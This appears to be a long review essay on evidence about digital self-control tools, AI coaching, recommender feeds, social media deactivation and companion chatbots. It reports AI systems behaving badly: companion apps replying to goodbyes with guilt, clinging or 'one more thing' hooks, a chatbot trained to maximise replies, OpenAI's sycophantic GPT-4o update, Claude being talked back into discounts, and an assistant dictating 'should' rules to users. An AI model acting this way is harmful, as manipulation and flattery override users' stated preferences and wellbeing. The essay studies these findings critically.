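*Bloom* (2025), by Jörke and colleagues, describes a four-week randomized trial in which 54 participants used one of two versions of an exercise app. Both let people set goals, plan workouts and track their activity, and one added a coaching chatbot and other features based on a language model. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), people with the AI version spent five times as long in the app, but average physical activity was about the same in both groups. The AI version did change participants' satisfaction and how they thought about exercise.

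This coach increased the time people spent in the app, which a company might count as success, but it did not measurably increase their exercise over four weeks. With 54 people, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and a change in attitude might affect behaviour later. The extra time in the app may also have been pleasant or useful in itself. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the use of a self-control tool as evidence of self-control.

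Other trials are more encouraging but smaller. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship*, a review, reports a 2025 pilot trial in which Oh and colleagues randomly assigned 36 patients. Patients who had a conversational AI were more physically active than the control group, but the review attributes this to constant engagement with the AI. If this means that only patients who kept using the AI were compared with the control group, those patients may have been more motivated from the start.

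People also like AI coaching. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching*, 632 people compared messages written by human experts with messages from a model trained on a psychological theory of behaviour change. When the messages matched their own readiness to change, 68% preferred the model's. The study did not measure physical activity, so it doesn't show whether the coaching works.

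*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes research that followed people for longer. The researchers used AI to put each participant's face on a video of a fitter person doing the same exercise, which the participant watched before training. The idea is that people try harder when they can see themselves succeeding. In a first study, 28 people spent a week doing crunches and wall-sits (holding a sitting position against a wall). Some watched the videos, some heard encouragement in a cloned version of their own voice, and a control group had neither. The videos improved crunches but had no reliable effect on wall-sits. The voice had no reliable effect on either exercise, and many participants found it funny or distracting.

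The researchers then ran a four-week study with 31 people, 18 of whom had taken part in the first one. In the last week, the video group's improvement since the first day was about 31 percentage points greater than the control group's for wall-sits and 28 points greater for crunches. The video group improved faster at first, but the difference in pace shrank after about two weeks, and in the final week the two groups' results changed at about the same rate. Participants' enjoyment peaked in the first week and then fell as they tired of the same clips.

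So personalized nudging partly wore off, but people kept what they had gained from it. He and colleagues think participants adopted the figure in the video as their own standard. On Ainslie's account that would be good, because confidence gained this way belongs to the person, not the tool. But the videos continued to the end, so nobody has tested whether the standard lasts without them. The control group saw no daily videos, so it is hard to know whether using participants' own faces mattered. Only 15 of the 31 were still active at the end. In the control group, those who finished had enjoyed the exercise more from the start, which probably made the videos look less effective than they were.

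The wider literature is similarly thin. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, a review of coaching in education and health, finds mixed results, with somewhat more consistent short-term benefits for health behaviour. *Artificial intelligence in obesity management* notes that most evaluations of chatbots in that field are small, short, non-randomized or mainly technical.

### Better decisions while the AI is there

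A good coach might improve its user's judgement enough that they eventually no longer need it. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which applies behavioural science to policy, tested something close to this on 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. Participants faced scenarios designed to bring out common errors. One group had no AI, and another could choose to open a chatbot. A "shown" group had to consult the chatbot before answering. A "reflective" group had to consult a version told to make them think instead of giving answers.

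In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting when a better room became available free of charge. In the control group, which had no AI, the share who stuck with the hotel was 29 percentage points higher if they had already paid a large non-refundable sum than if they had paid a small one. In the shown group, the difference was 16 points. In another scenario, a taxi driver took the more reliable route to the airport, and participants heard either that the driver had bad luck or that the trip went smoothly. Hearing about bad luck raised the share who switched to the worse route by 32 points in the control group, but by only 10 points in the shown group.

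The AI also largely kept an irrelevant number from influencing people's guesses. After seeing either 100 or 50,000, participants guessed how many babies are born in the United States each day. The larger number raised the median guess by about 24,000 without AI and by 2,000 in the shown group.

With magazine subscriptions, though, the AI made things worse. Marketers sometimes add a clearly inferior offer to make an expensive one look good. This decoy worked on the shown group but not on the control group. In BIT's own tests, the chatbot could correctly explain that the decoy pushes people towards the expensive offer, and then recommend that offer as the most logical choice.

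BIT then took the AI away and gave everyone two new problems, one about money already spent and one with a decoy option. The groups, including the reflective one, no longer differed significantly. Neither the AI's help nor the harm from its bad advice on subscriptions carried over to these problems.

This is a fairly weak test of learning, since participants spent only a few minutes with the chatbot and faced the new problems in the same sitting. Dropout also complicates the results, because 94% of the control group finished, compared with 70% of the shown group and 65% of the reflective group. The people who remained in those last two groups may have been more patient or keener on AI. None of the scenarios involved temptation. The woman already knows that watching until half past midnight is a mistake, so correcting errors of reasoning might not help her stop.

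### When the assistant is the temptation

An AI system can also be a temptation that a person needs to resist. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, a researcher could hand his work to an AI and never become skilled. Two randomized trials have measured how such a shortcut affects learning.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised it, and then they sat an exam without notes or AI. During practice, one group had only their books and notes, a second could use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and a third could use a tutoring version that contained the teachers' solutions and was told to give hints but not answers.

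The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. On the mathematics exam, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, who had used a textbook without AI. Many of the chatbot users had asked it for the answers. The tutor limited what the AI would do for students, which removed most of the harm, and its users did about as well on the exam as the control group.

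Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among adults. They asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group was slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to do much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

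It is less clear that these losses come from compulsion. Bastani's students did not realize that they had learned less, which looks more like a misjudgement than knowingly giving in to temptation. A student who mistakes a finished worksheet for understanding has no reason to restrict her own use of AI. Neither trial let participants give up the AI in advance, which would have shown whether any of them saw it as a temptation.

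The tutor came closest in these trials to a working commitment device, because it did not give students the answer when they wanted it. But the researchers imposed that restriction, rather than the students, and a student working at home could get around it by opening an ordinary chatbot.

### Arguing with the enforcer

None of these trials tests an AI that binds its user. People could ignore the Intent Assistant's pop-ups and MindShift's messages, and they could stay in an app after Time2Stop interrupted them. The trials therefore measure how well AI can remind and persuade people, but not whether it could hold them to a plan they were trying to escape.

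The tools would also be easy to get around. MindShift asked users to classify their own visits and sent a message only if they called a visit habitual. Over the five weeks, participants put about 14% of their 54,467 app openings in that category and described most of the rest as tasks or relaxation. Many of those answers were surely honest, but nobody checked them, and users could avoid the message with one tap.

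The Intent Assistant has a more sophisticated weakness. If the woman marks a pop-up as mistaken and explains that a cookery clip is research for Saturday's dinner, the model writes a correction that lowers the score for similar clips. This is the right response if she is telling the truth, but if she isn't, she has trained her monitor to overlook the lapse. Participants in the trial marked only 50 pop-ups as incorrect, but they had little reason to dispute pop-ups that would disappear by themselves, and would have more reason to argue with software that could block them.

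A case from outside self-control suggests what might happen when a user tries to talk an assistant out of enforcing a limit. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic let its chatbot Claude run a small shop in the company's office. Employees talked Claude into giving them discounts. After one of them questioned the discounts, Claude announced a plan to stop, but within days it was offering them again. Newer models may be firmer, but the shop's customers had less at stake than a person who badly wants something and knows which of her own excuses sound best.

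An AI is better than a timer at blocking an app because it can take reasons into account, so it can unblock the app when the user needs to help a friend in trouble. This also makes it easier to defeat, because a tempted user can give it reasons. A more intelligent model would be better at spotting weak excuses, but the user could ask another chatbot to write a stronger one.

A designer could let the AI judge facts and ignore pleas. At breakfast, the woman might allow only messages from three named friends after eleven. At night, the software would compare the screen with that list and ignore any argument she typed. Alternatively, she could argue with the AI, but an ordinary timer would delay any change she won until the next day, as Phone Dashboard did with changes to limits. Both designs give up some flexibility, since the app would stay locked in an emergency she had not foreseen. A trial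 could randomly assign people to these designs, count how many late-night appeals succeed, and ask the users a week later which appeals should have succeeded.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with an AI assistant, describes users who repeatedly asked whether their spending, gaming or social media habits were acceptable. The assistant told them what they "should" and "must" do without asking what mattered to them, and they often adopted its rules as their own without arguing. The conversations don't show whether they kept those rules. A person who did might well get to bed on time, but she would be following the assistant's judgement of how to live without having compared it with her own.

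## Evidence from recommender feeds

The trials of app limits and AI coaches involved a few thousand volunteers, whereas more than five billion people use social media. They average over two hours a day on it, according to Allcott and colleagues, and a recommender system usually determines what they see first. To check whether people want what these systems show them, researchers have asked users to rate their own feeds and paid people to give up their feeds.

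### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

In April 2023, Twitter's ranking software predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as whether the user would reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether people wanted the tweets this software chose. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets in each person's feed. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order.

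The chronological list is a useful comparison because a feed full of angry posts might only show that its owner follows angry people. The comparison doesn't completely remove the software's influence, since people often follow accounts the software has shown them.

For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see others like it. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with chronological order, but participants rated Twitter's selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological list overall, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower.

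The political tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose expressed much more anger than those in the chronological list (0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier (0.37 standard deviations). They also lowered readers' opinion of the other political side. Overall, Twitter's selection made readers feel more of all four emotions in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make people happier and less angry, on the assumption that pleasant feelings bring users back.

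The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also rated tweets one at a time, so their ratings are weak evidence of how long they wanted to keep reading. The woman with the video app could truthfully say after each cookery clip that she wants to see more like it, and still wish she had stopped at eleven. An audit like this can find content that people don't want but miss compulsive use of content they like.

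### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed for each participant from the ten tweets that person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, and its tweets had made readers happier. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It also had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ detectably between this feed and Twitter's.

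A quick "yes" to a tweet is a stated preference, which may be far from what the person would value after more thought. They might, for example, decide they want to know what the other side believes. The simulation also drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which engagement ranking had selected, so few may have been civil tweets from political opponents.

Many tweets had the same rating, and in another version the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the reader's political opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more from their own side. Readers lost nothing by their own ratings, but the researchers decided how to break ties for them. A company could instead break ties in favour of the tweets that would keep readers on the platform longest.

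### What software learns from snap decisions

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether algorithms learn different things from hurried choices than from careful ones. They asked 981 people online to choose four films recommended by strangers, and randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested a race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a fast clock that showed milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and a slow clock.

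Hurried participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, and the other participants were 1.4 points more likely. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher on average, and the other algorithm ranked them about one place higher.

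A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave less clear results. Participants showed no statistically significant favouritism in either condition, and the estimate was slightly smaller for those in a hurry. The algorithms still favoured the participants' own group, by 3.3 places after training on hurried choices and 1.9 after training on careful ones. An algorithm that averages many choices and sorts by the result can turn a small difference in clicks into an obvious difference in rank, even if the small difference arose by chance. This experiment therefore offers only weak evidence that haste was the cause.

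Agan and colleagues also audited Facebook's News Feed. During video calls, 662 American users shared their screens and rated the posts by people among the first 60 items, from 1 ("can skip") to 7. Among posts that users wanted equally, those by someone of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. Among 200 users in India, posts by someone of the user's own religion, Hindu or Muslim, appeared 1.11 places higher. The ratings themselves showed little favouritism in either country.

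In the American data, just one place in sixty was enough to rank the least wanted quarter of posts from a user's own group above the second least wanted quarter from everyone else. How much people wanted a post therefore seems to have had little effect on where it appeared.

For 104 of the Americans, the researchers also recorded the ten posts each user had most recently reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race had written 59.9% of these, compared with 50.5% of the first ten posts Facebook showed and 44.7% of the ten that users said they most wanted to see. The feed therefore showed a larger share of own-race posts than users said they wanted, but a smaller share than they engaged with. This engagement may partly reflect the feed, since users could react only to posts they saw.

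The audit found no such gap in the friends Facebook suggested to Americans. This fits the theory that haste produces the bias, because people in a separate survey said they thought more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. But the two algorithms differ in other ways that outsiders can't inspect. The researchers also measured preferences differently, asking how familiar a suggested friend was rather than how much the user wanted to see that person.

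Agan and colleagues propose a correction that needs only a small survey. Suppose people open 40% of the cookery clips they are offered but say they want only 25%, and open 15% of the lectures but say they want 30%. The software could subtract 15 points from its predicted click rate for any new cookery clip and add 15 points for any new lecture. A cookery clip with a predicted rate of 45% would then score 30, while a lecture with a predicted rate of 20% would score 35 and rank above it.

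A company with too few survey answers could instead compare automatic actions, such as letting a video play, with more deliberate ones, such as writing a comment. This method is cruder, because people can put a lot of thought into a furious reply and later regret it.

The two audits had different results on what happens when people's stated preferences guide the ranking. Agan's results suggest that ranking this way would reduce favouritism by race or religion. In Milli's simulation, it may have increased exposure to the reader's own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that readers' political favouritism may be partly deliberate. If so, a feed could follow stated preferences and still leave readers more one-sided.

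### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Deactivation experiments show how people fare without a platform. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Deactivation raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, the same gain that payments for cutting back produced in the Phone Dashboard trial.

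*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger trial from the weeks before the 2020 American election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who used the platform for more than 15 minutes a day. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that both groups would think of themselves as taking part in a deactivation study. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the previous four weeks.

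Leaving Facebook for the longer period improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes. In one review, the average psychological intervention improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, so the Facebook and Instagram effects were roughly 22% and 15% as large. The Facebook effect seemed to come mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but the researchers had not planned those comparisons.

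Most of the time freed from Facebook, and all the time freed from Instagram, went to other smartphone apps. The trial therefore mostly compared these two platforms with the apps participants opened instead. If those apps were also engagement-optimized feeds, the results could understate the benefit of leaving such feeds altogether.

The sample included only people who had agreed to deactivate for $25 a week, so it may have left out those who valued the platforms most. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, although the independent academics had final authority over the analysis and text. Participants also deactivated individually, while most of their friends stayed on the platforms.

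These small gains in mood are hard to reconcile with the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year that each platform is supposedly worth to its American users. Mood is only part of what people care about, and someone might accept slightly more anxiety in exchange for news of her family. People might also overestimate how much they would miss a platform. Or researchers may be asking the wrong question when they measure a platform's value in the usual way.

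### A trap that nobody can leave alone

Economists often measure the value of a free service by asking how much they would have to pay someone to give it up. That amount depends on whether other people use it. A student might demand a large sum to leave Instagram because her friends arrange their weekends there, yet wish that none of them had ever joined.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separated these two judgements among more than 1,000 American college students. Students first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using it. They then gave their price for deactivating when all the other participants at their university had been asked to do the same. Finally, they said how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for every participant at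 their university, including themselves, to deactivate. The researchers told students that their answers could determine real offers of money, to give them a reason to answer truthfully.

The average user wanted to be paid $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if no one else left. These amounts fell to $39 and $37 when other students might leave too. The average user was willing to pay $24 to have everyone leave TikTok and $6 to have everyone leave Instagram.

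Suppose a month in which nobody on campus uses the platform is worth $0 to a student. The averages then give the following values for her other options, which explain why she stays.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −$79 | −$53 |

If she quits TikTok while others stay, she goes from −$24 to −$79. Even a strict blocker that worked perfectly would make her worse off, and she would be right to refuse it. This can happen without present bias, because she would judge the choice the same way in advance as in the moment. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product because others do, although they would prefer that it didn't exist.

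Half an hour a day on Instagram might be enough for a user to find out her friends' plans, so a daily limit could free up her evening while avoiding most of the missing out socially that would come with leaving. This may be one reason participants in the Phone Dashboard trial chose limits so readily.

Among users who wished a platform could be shut down for them and their friends, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction. Students who did not use the platforms also wanted them gone, and 83% of non-users would pay something for a campus-wide break from TikTok. Someone who never opens an app can still lose out if her friends start socializing there.

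*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), the published paper on the experiment, concludes that TikTok and Instagram benefit these students by the standard measure but leave them worse off once it counts the harm to non-users. This weakens estimates of a platform's value that assume other people keep using it. The true value may not be negative for the whole population, since older adults may worry less about missing out and use the platforms more for information.

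The students' answers were also not entirely consistent. In the experiment, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus for those four weeks, but when asked directly, only 33% of users said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some students may have liked the idea of a month's break together without wanting the app to disappear. For Instagram, the difference ran the other way, with figures of 46% in the experiment and 57% when asked directly. Only 5% of participants wanted a world without Maps, an app with no social side.

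The trap could let companies increase use without improving a product, by making it more unpleasant to be without. For example, Bursztyn and colleagues note that TikTok hides comments from people without an account and that X, formerly Twitter, blocks full threads. A company might also choose notifications that make people feel left out.

Friends could escape the trap by making a commitment together, for instance by agreeing to stay off an app after ten at night. Each person's commitment would then make it easier for the others to keep theirs. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that works with retailers to organise shared breaks from social media. They therefore have a commercial interest in whether many people will take part, which they acknowledge is an open question.

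Under the trap, people who leave alone should be worse off, yet those who left Facebook alone in 2020 felt slightly better. The two findings come from different groups and different measures. A student who misses a party invitation may lose something she values without feeling more depressed or anxious over the month. The students may also have exaggerated how bad leaving would be, which researchers could test by asking them again after they leave.

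### An interface that starts with a search

People who stay on a platform may still want to use it differently. Before testing SwitchTube, their YouTube app, Lukoff and colleagues asked 606 American YouTube users what they wanted to change. Of the goals people mentioned, 37% were to spend less time on YouTube. Another 51%, which a time limit would not address, were about the kind of videos they watched, such as more educational ones or fewer meaningless ones.

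The researchers then recruited 46 people who wanted to change their habits and had each of them use three versions of SwitchTube for one week each. The recommendations-first version opened on an endless list of popular videos and played related ones automatically. The search-first version opened on a search bar, with recommendations off by default and no autoplay. The third version let people switch between the two whenever they liked. Participants rated their sessions on scales from 1 to 7, and the table gives the median ratings.

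| | Recommendations first | Search first | Switchable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Fit with personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Videos started in the week | 16.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Minutes in the app in the week | 117 | 145 | 107 |

The search-first version scored higher than the recommendations-first version on all three ratings, although people spent more time in the search-first version. They started fewer videos but watched each one for longer. This resembles the earlier model's example of a feed that stays interesting for longer, which raises both engagement and welfare. The switchable version scored highest on every rating, but its lead over the search-first version was statistically significant only for satisfaction.

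People with the switchable version changed modes a median of 8.5 times in the week. They often searched for a particular video first and turned on recommendations once they had found it, so they didn't see a page of tempting videos before doing what they came to do. They could leave the search-first mode at any time, so it was at most a soft commitment. Lukoff and colleagues think the mode worked because it kept temptations out of sight, which takes less willpower than resisting them.

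The comparison probably makes the search-first design look better than it is. The recommendations were not personalized, because the researchers had limited access to YouTube's data, and the researchers deliberately made the recommendations-first version distracting by adding the word "viral" to every search. YouTube's real recommendations might have been more satisfying and harder to leave. Participants always used the switchable version last, so the order might partly explain its good ratings and low viewing time. The researchers also didn't measure whether people watched more or less on YouTube itself, where they had been spending about 87 minutes a day on their phones.

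### Who sets the objective

Lukoff and colleagues suggest that designers could use the 145-minute figure to persuade a company that a search-first mode need not hurt its business. But a company paid by advertisers would have good reason to hesitate, because the version people liked best had the lowest viewing time, and personalized recommendations would probably have increased use of the recommendations-first version.

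Chronological ranking gives users more control, since they choose which accounts to follow. Twitter offered it as an option, but the company's experiments imply that people spend less time on the platform when they use it. The effect of Milli's stated-preference feed on engagement is unknown because the researchers only simulated the feed. With that feed or Agan's correction, the company would still choose which questions users answer and how much weight their answers get. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, the nonprofit platform Mastodon lets users tune the recommendation algorithms themselves.

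Software on the user's own device could work without a company's agreement. The woman might tell it in plain language that she wants cookery in the evening but nothing that leads to another clip after eleven, and it could hide or reorder videos to match. Language models can already do part of this work. When Milli and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the emotion and hostility in tweets, its judgements led to the same broad conclusions as those of human readers. Judging tone is easier than predicting which tweets a particular person will be glad to have read, and GPT-4 was given only the text, without images or links.

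Such software would also depend on access to the platform. When Lukoff's team built SwitchTube, YouTube gave developers a daily quota of 10,000 units, down from a million in earlier research. Each search used 100 units, so all of the app's users had to share 100 searches a day. The team requested a larger quota through the official form, got no reply, and had to pay for a different search service. A browser extension like Milli's can read whatever is on the user's screen, but if it only filters, it can't show a better video that the platform never sent.

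### Separating compulsion from pressure and enjoyment

Suppose three students each spend two hours a day on Instagram. One enjoys it, another would rather read but fears missing her friends' plans, and the third keeps opening the app after deciding to stop. An audit based on their ratings of posts might not distinguish them, since all three might like what they see. If they deactivated their accounts and their average mood improved slightly, the average would not show who had benefited.

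The three students would respond differently to commitment devices. The student who enjoys Instagram would not want a daily limit or a campus-wide break. The one who is afraid of missing out would refuse to leave by themselves but might pay for everyone to leave. The third would want a limit even if nobody else had one, provided she could foresee her lapses.

Most people probably have a mixture of these motives, and the mixture can change during an evening. Social pressure might explain why the woman keeps a video app that her friends talk about, but it doesn't explain well why she watches a fourth cookery clip after midnight, since none of them will ask her about it.

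A trial could randomly assign groups of friends to individual limits, a shared limit or no limit, and ask them some weeks later which they would choose to keep. If shared limits reduced use much more than individual ones, social pressure would be an important cause of excess use. If individual limits worked just as well, people could tackle most of their excess use on their own phones.

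## Evidence from companion chatbots

People sometimes say goodbye to a companion chatbot, which they have no reason to do with a video feed. If the woman with the video app tells a companion chatbot that she is going to bed, the company has her stated preference in writing just when it would gain from her staying. The chatbot's reply shows whether the software serves her preference or the company's interest.

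Chai and Replika, two of the better-known companion apps, have millions of active users, according to Harvard University's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes a companion inside the Grok app and stuffed toys that use a language model to talk to children as young as three. People also turn to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for comfort, so the problem isn't confined to apps marketed as companions.

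### Persona, memory and a reward for replies

A companion chatbot is an ordinary language model that the company or another user has instructed to answer as a particular character, such as a patient friend or a jealous vampire. Many apps also save notes from earlier conversations and add them to the model's input before each reply, so the character can ask about an interview the user mentioned in a previous chat.

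A companion chatbot gives users something they value and could lose. The University of British Columbia news release *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* reports that Character.ai shows people who try to delete their accounts a pop-up about the love and memories they are about to give up. Students stayed on Instagram largely because their friends were there, but a companion can keep a user who knows nobody else on the app, because no other service has her history with it.

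A developer can also train for retention directly. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, described how Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app, did this with the technology of the time:

1. The company fine-tuned GPT-J, a freely available language model, on novels and other literature. Ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland.
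2. It trained a smaller model on records of real conversations to predict whether a user would write back. A reply that got an answer counted as engaging, and the last reply before the user left counted as a failure.
3. For each new message, the chatbot drafted several replies (four in the early tests), and the app sent the one with the highest score.

Suppose the woman chats for a while and then writes that she is going to bed. The character answers "Sleep well", and she puts her phone down. This scoring rule counts every earlier reply as a success and "Sleep well" as the failure. The next time she mentions bed, the app might have one draft that wishes her good night, with a 20% chance of getting an answer, and another that asks what upset her at lunch, with a 70% chance. The app sends the second, so the chatbot can keep her up without any engineer deciding that it should.

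In live tests that assigned at least 10,000 new users to each version, the method lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. For example, if 10% of users would otherwise still have been active after a month, the method would raise that to about 13%. Each tenfold increase in training examples added roughly 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

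Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk for longer when they are enjoying themselves, but Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives reason to doubt this. Retention is somewhat better evidence of benefit, but naivety or habit formation could also bring users back, and the tests didn't measure users' mood or sleep.

### When approval misled OpenAI

Training a chatbot on users' approval can also carry risks, even though a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is better evidence of what users want than whether they kept typing. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on such ratings from ChatGPT users. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

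In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. Besides flattering people, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company believed that its changes, including the ratings, had together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its pre-release tests did not track sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

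Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI was trying to keep people online. The problem was that people rate a reply just after reading it, so the rating comes from the same self that clicks. If the woman asks at 10:40 whether tonight could count as an exception, a chatbot that agrees will probably get the higher rating. The update's flattery was blatant enough for users to notice within days, but a milder version might have pleased them for much longer.

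### Replies to 1,200 goodbyes

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues tested how six companion apps respond when someone leaves. They started 200 fresh conversations with each app, and in each one sent four messages and then a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." Two people classified the replies.

Some of the manipulative replies told the user she was leaving too soon, hinted at something she would miss, or implied that the chatbot would suffer without her. Others pressed her with questions, ignored her goodbye, or described grabbing her by the arm. PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics after 59% of goodbyes, Talkie after 57%, Replika after 31%, Character.ai after 26.5% and Chai after 13.5%. Flourish, an app designed for mental health and well-being, never used any of them.

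Published figures for the share of manipulative replies differ. An early version of the paper gave 43%, and a later one gives 37.4%. The later figure matches the counts for the five apps other than Flourish, which total 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000. Flourish had none, and including it would lower the share to 31%. Neither calculation produces 43%, so 37% is the better figure, as long as it is clear that it excludes Flourish. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, a podcast that includes an interview with De Freitas, rounds the five-app figure up to nearly 40%.

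These results don't show that more than a third of conversations end this way, because the researchers sent the goodbyes themselves, and in a preliminary study of three apps only about a quarter of real users said goodbye before leaving. The researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and some of these characters may have tried to keep users from leaving because their creators wrote them as possessive lovers.

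Chai's rate is also lower than its history would suggest. The company had published a method that counted the last reply before a user left as a failure. Two years later, its app had the fewest manipulative goodbyes of the five. Chai may have changed its system in the meantime. Either way, we can't tell from a company's past training for engagement how its chatbot will respond when a user tries to leave.

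### What kept people talking

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas's team ran three experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the main one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4, and then sent a goodbye. Jessie answered with a randomly assigned reply, either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies modelled on those from the apps. Participants could then end the chat by pressing a button, or stay for up to ten more minutes.

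In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an invented app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows these results alongside those from the audit of real apps.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
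| "One more thing" (fear of missing out) | 16% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "Leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I need you" | 21% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The best-known result is that they raised engagement by up to 14 times. That figure comes from participants who were told that the chatbot had one more thing to say, and who then sent nearly 16 times as many messages as the neutral group, or 14 times *more*. The multiple is large mainly because most people in the neutral group, who received a polite farewell, sent nothing. The most effective reply kept people 82 seconds longer than the neutral one.

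That is much less than a whole evening, and the experiment could not show whether a person who stays for 82 seconds goes on to stay for an hour. The participants were paid volunteers who had talked to Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year might find it harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore its pleas.

Enjoyment doesn't seem to explain why people stayed. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment at about 57. The promise worked equally well after five-minute and fifteen-minute chats. More curious people also tended to expect more enjoyment, so the two feelings are hard to separate in any one person, but random assignment shows that the promise changed only curiosity.

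The clingier replies worked partly by making people angry. Angry participants sent more messages and wrote more words but did not stay longer, probably because they were writing short retorts. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had answered a manipulative reply. In 75% of these, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of participants answered politely. One offered to come back after eight that evening, even though the chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm.

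Much of this is politeness, a habit people carry over to software from dealing with one another, and little of it is compulsion. Still, the software caused participants to act against their stated preference, because they said they were leaving and then stayed without expecting to enjoy it more.

### The tactic that costs the company nothing

A company might hesitate to use these replies if they drove customers away. When the chatbot grabbed the user's arm and pleaded with her, people said they would be much more likely to quit the app and warn others about it, and they held the company more responsible. The promise of one more thing kept people longest but had no detectable effect on any of these measures.

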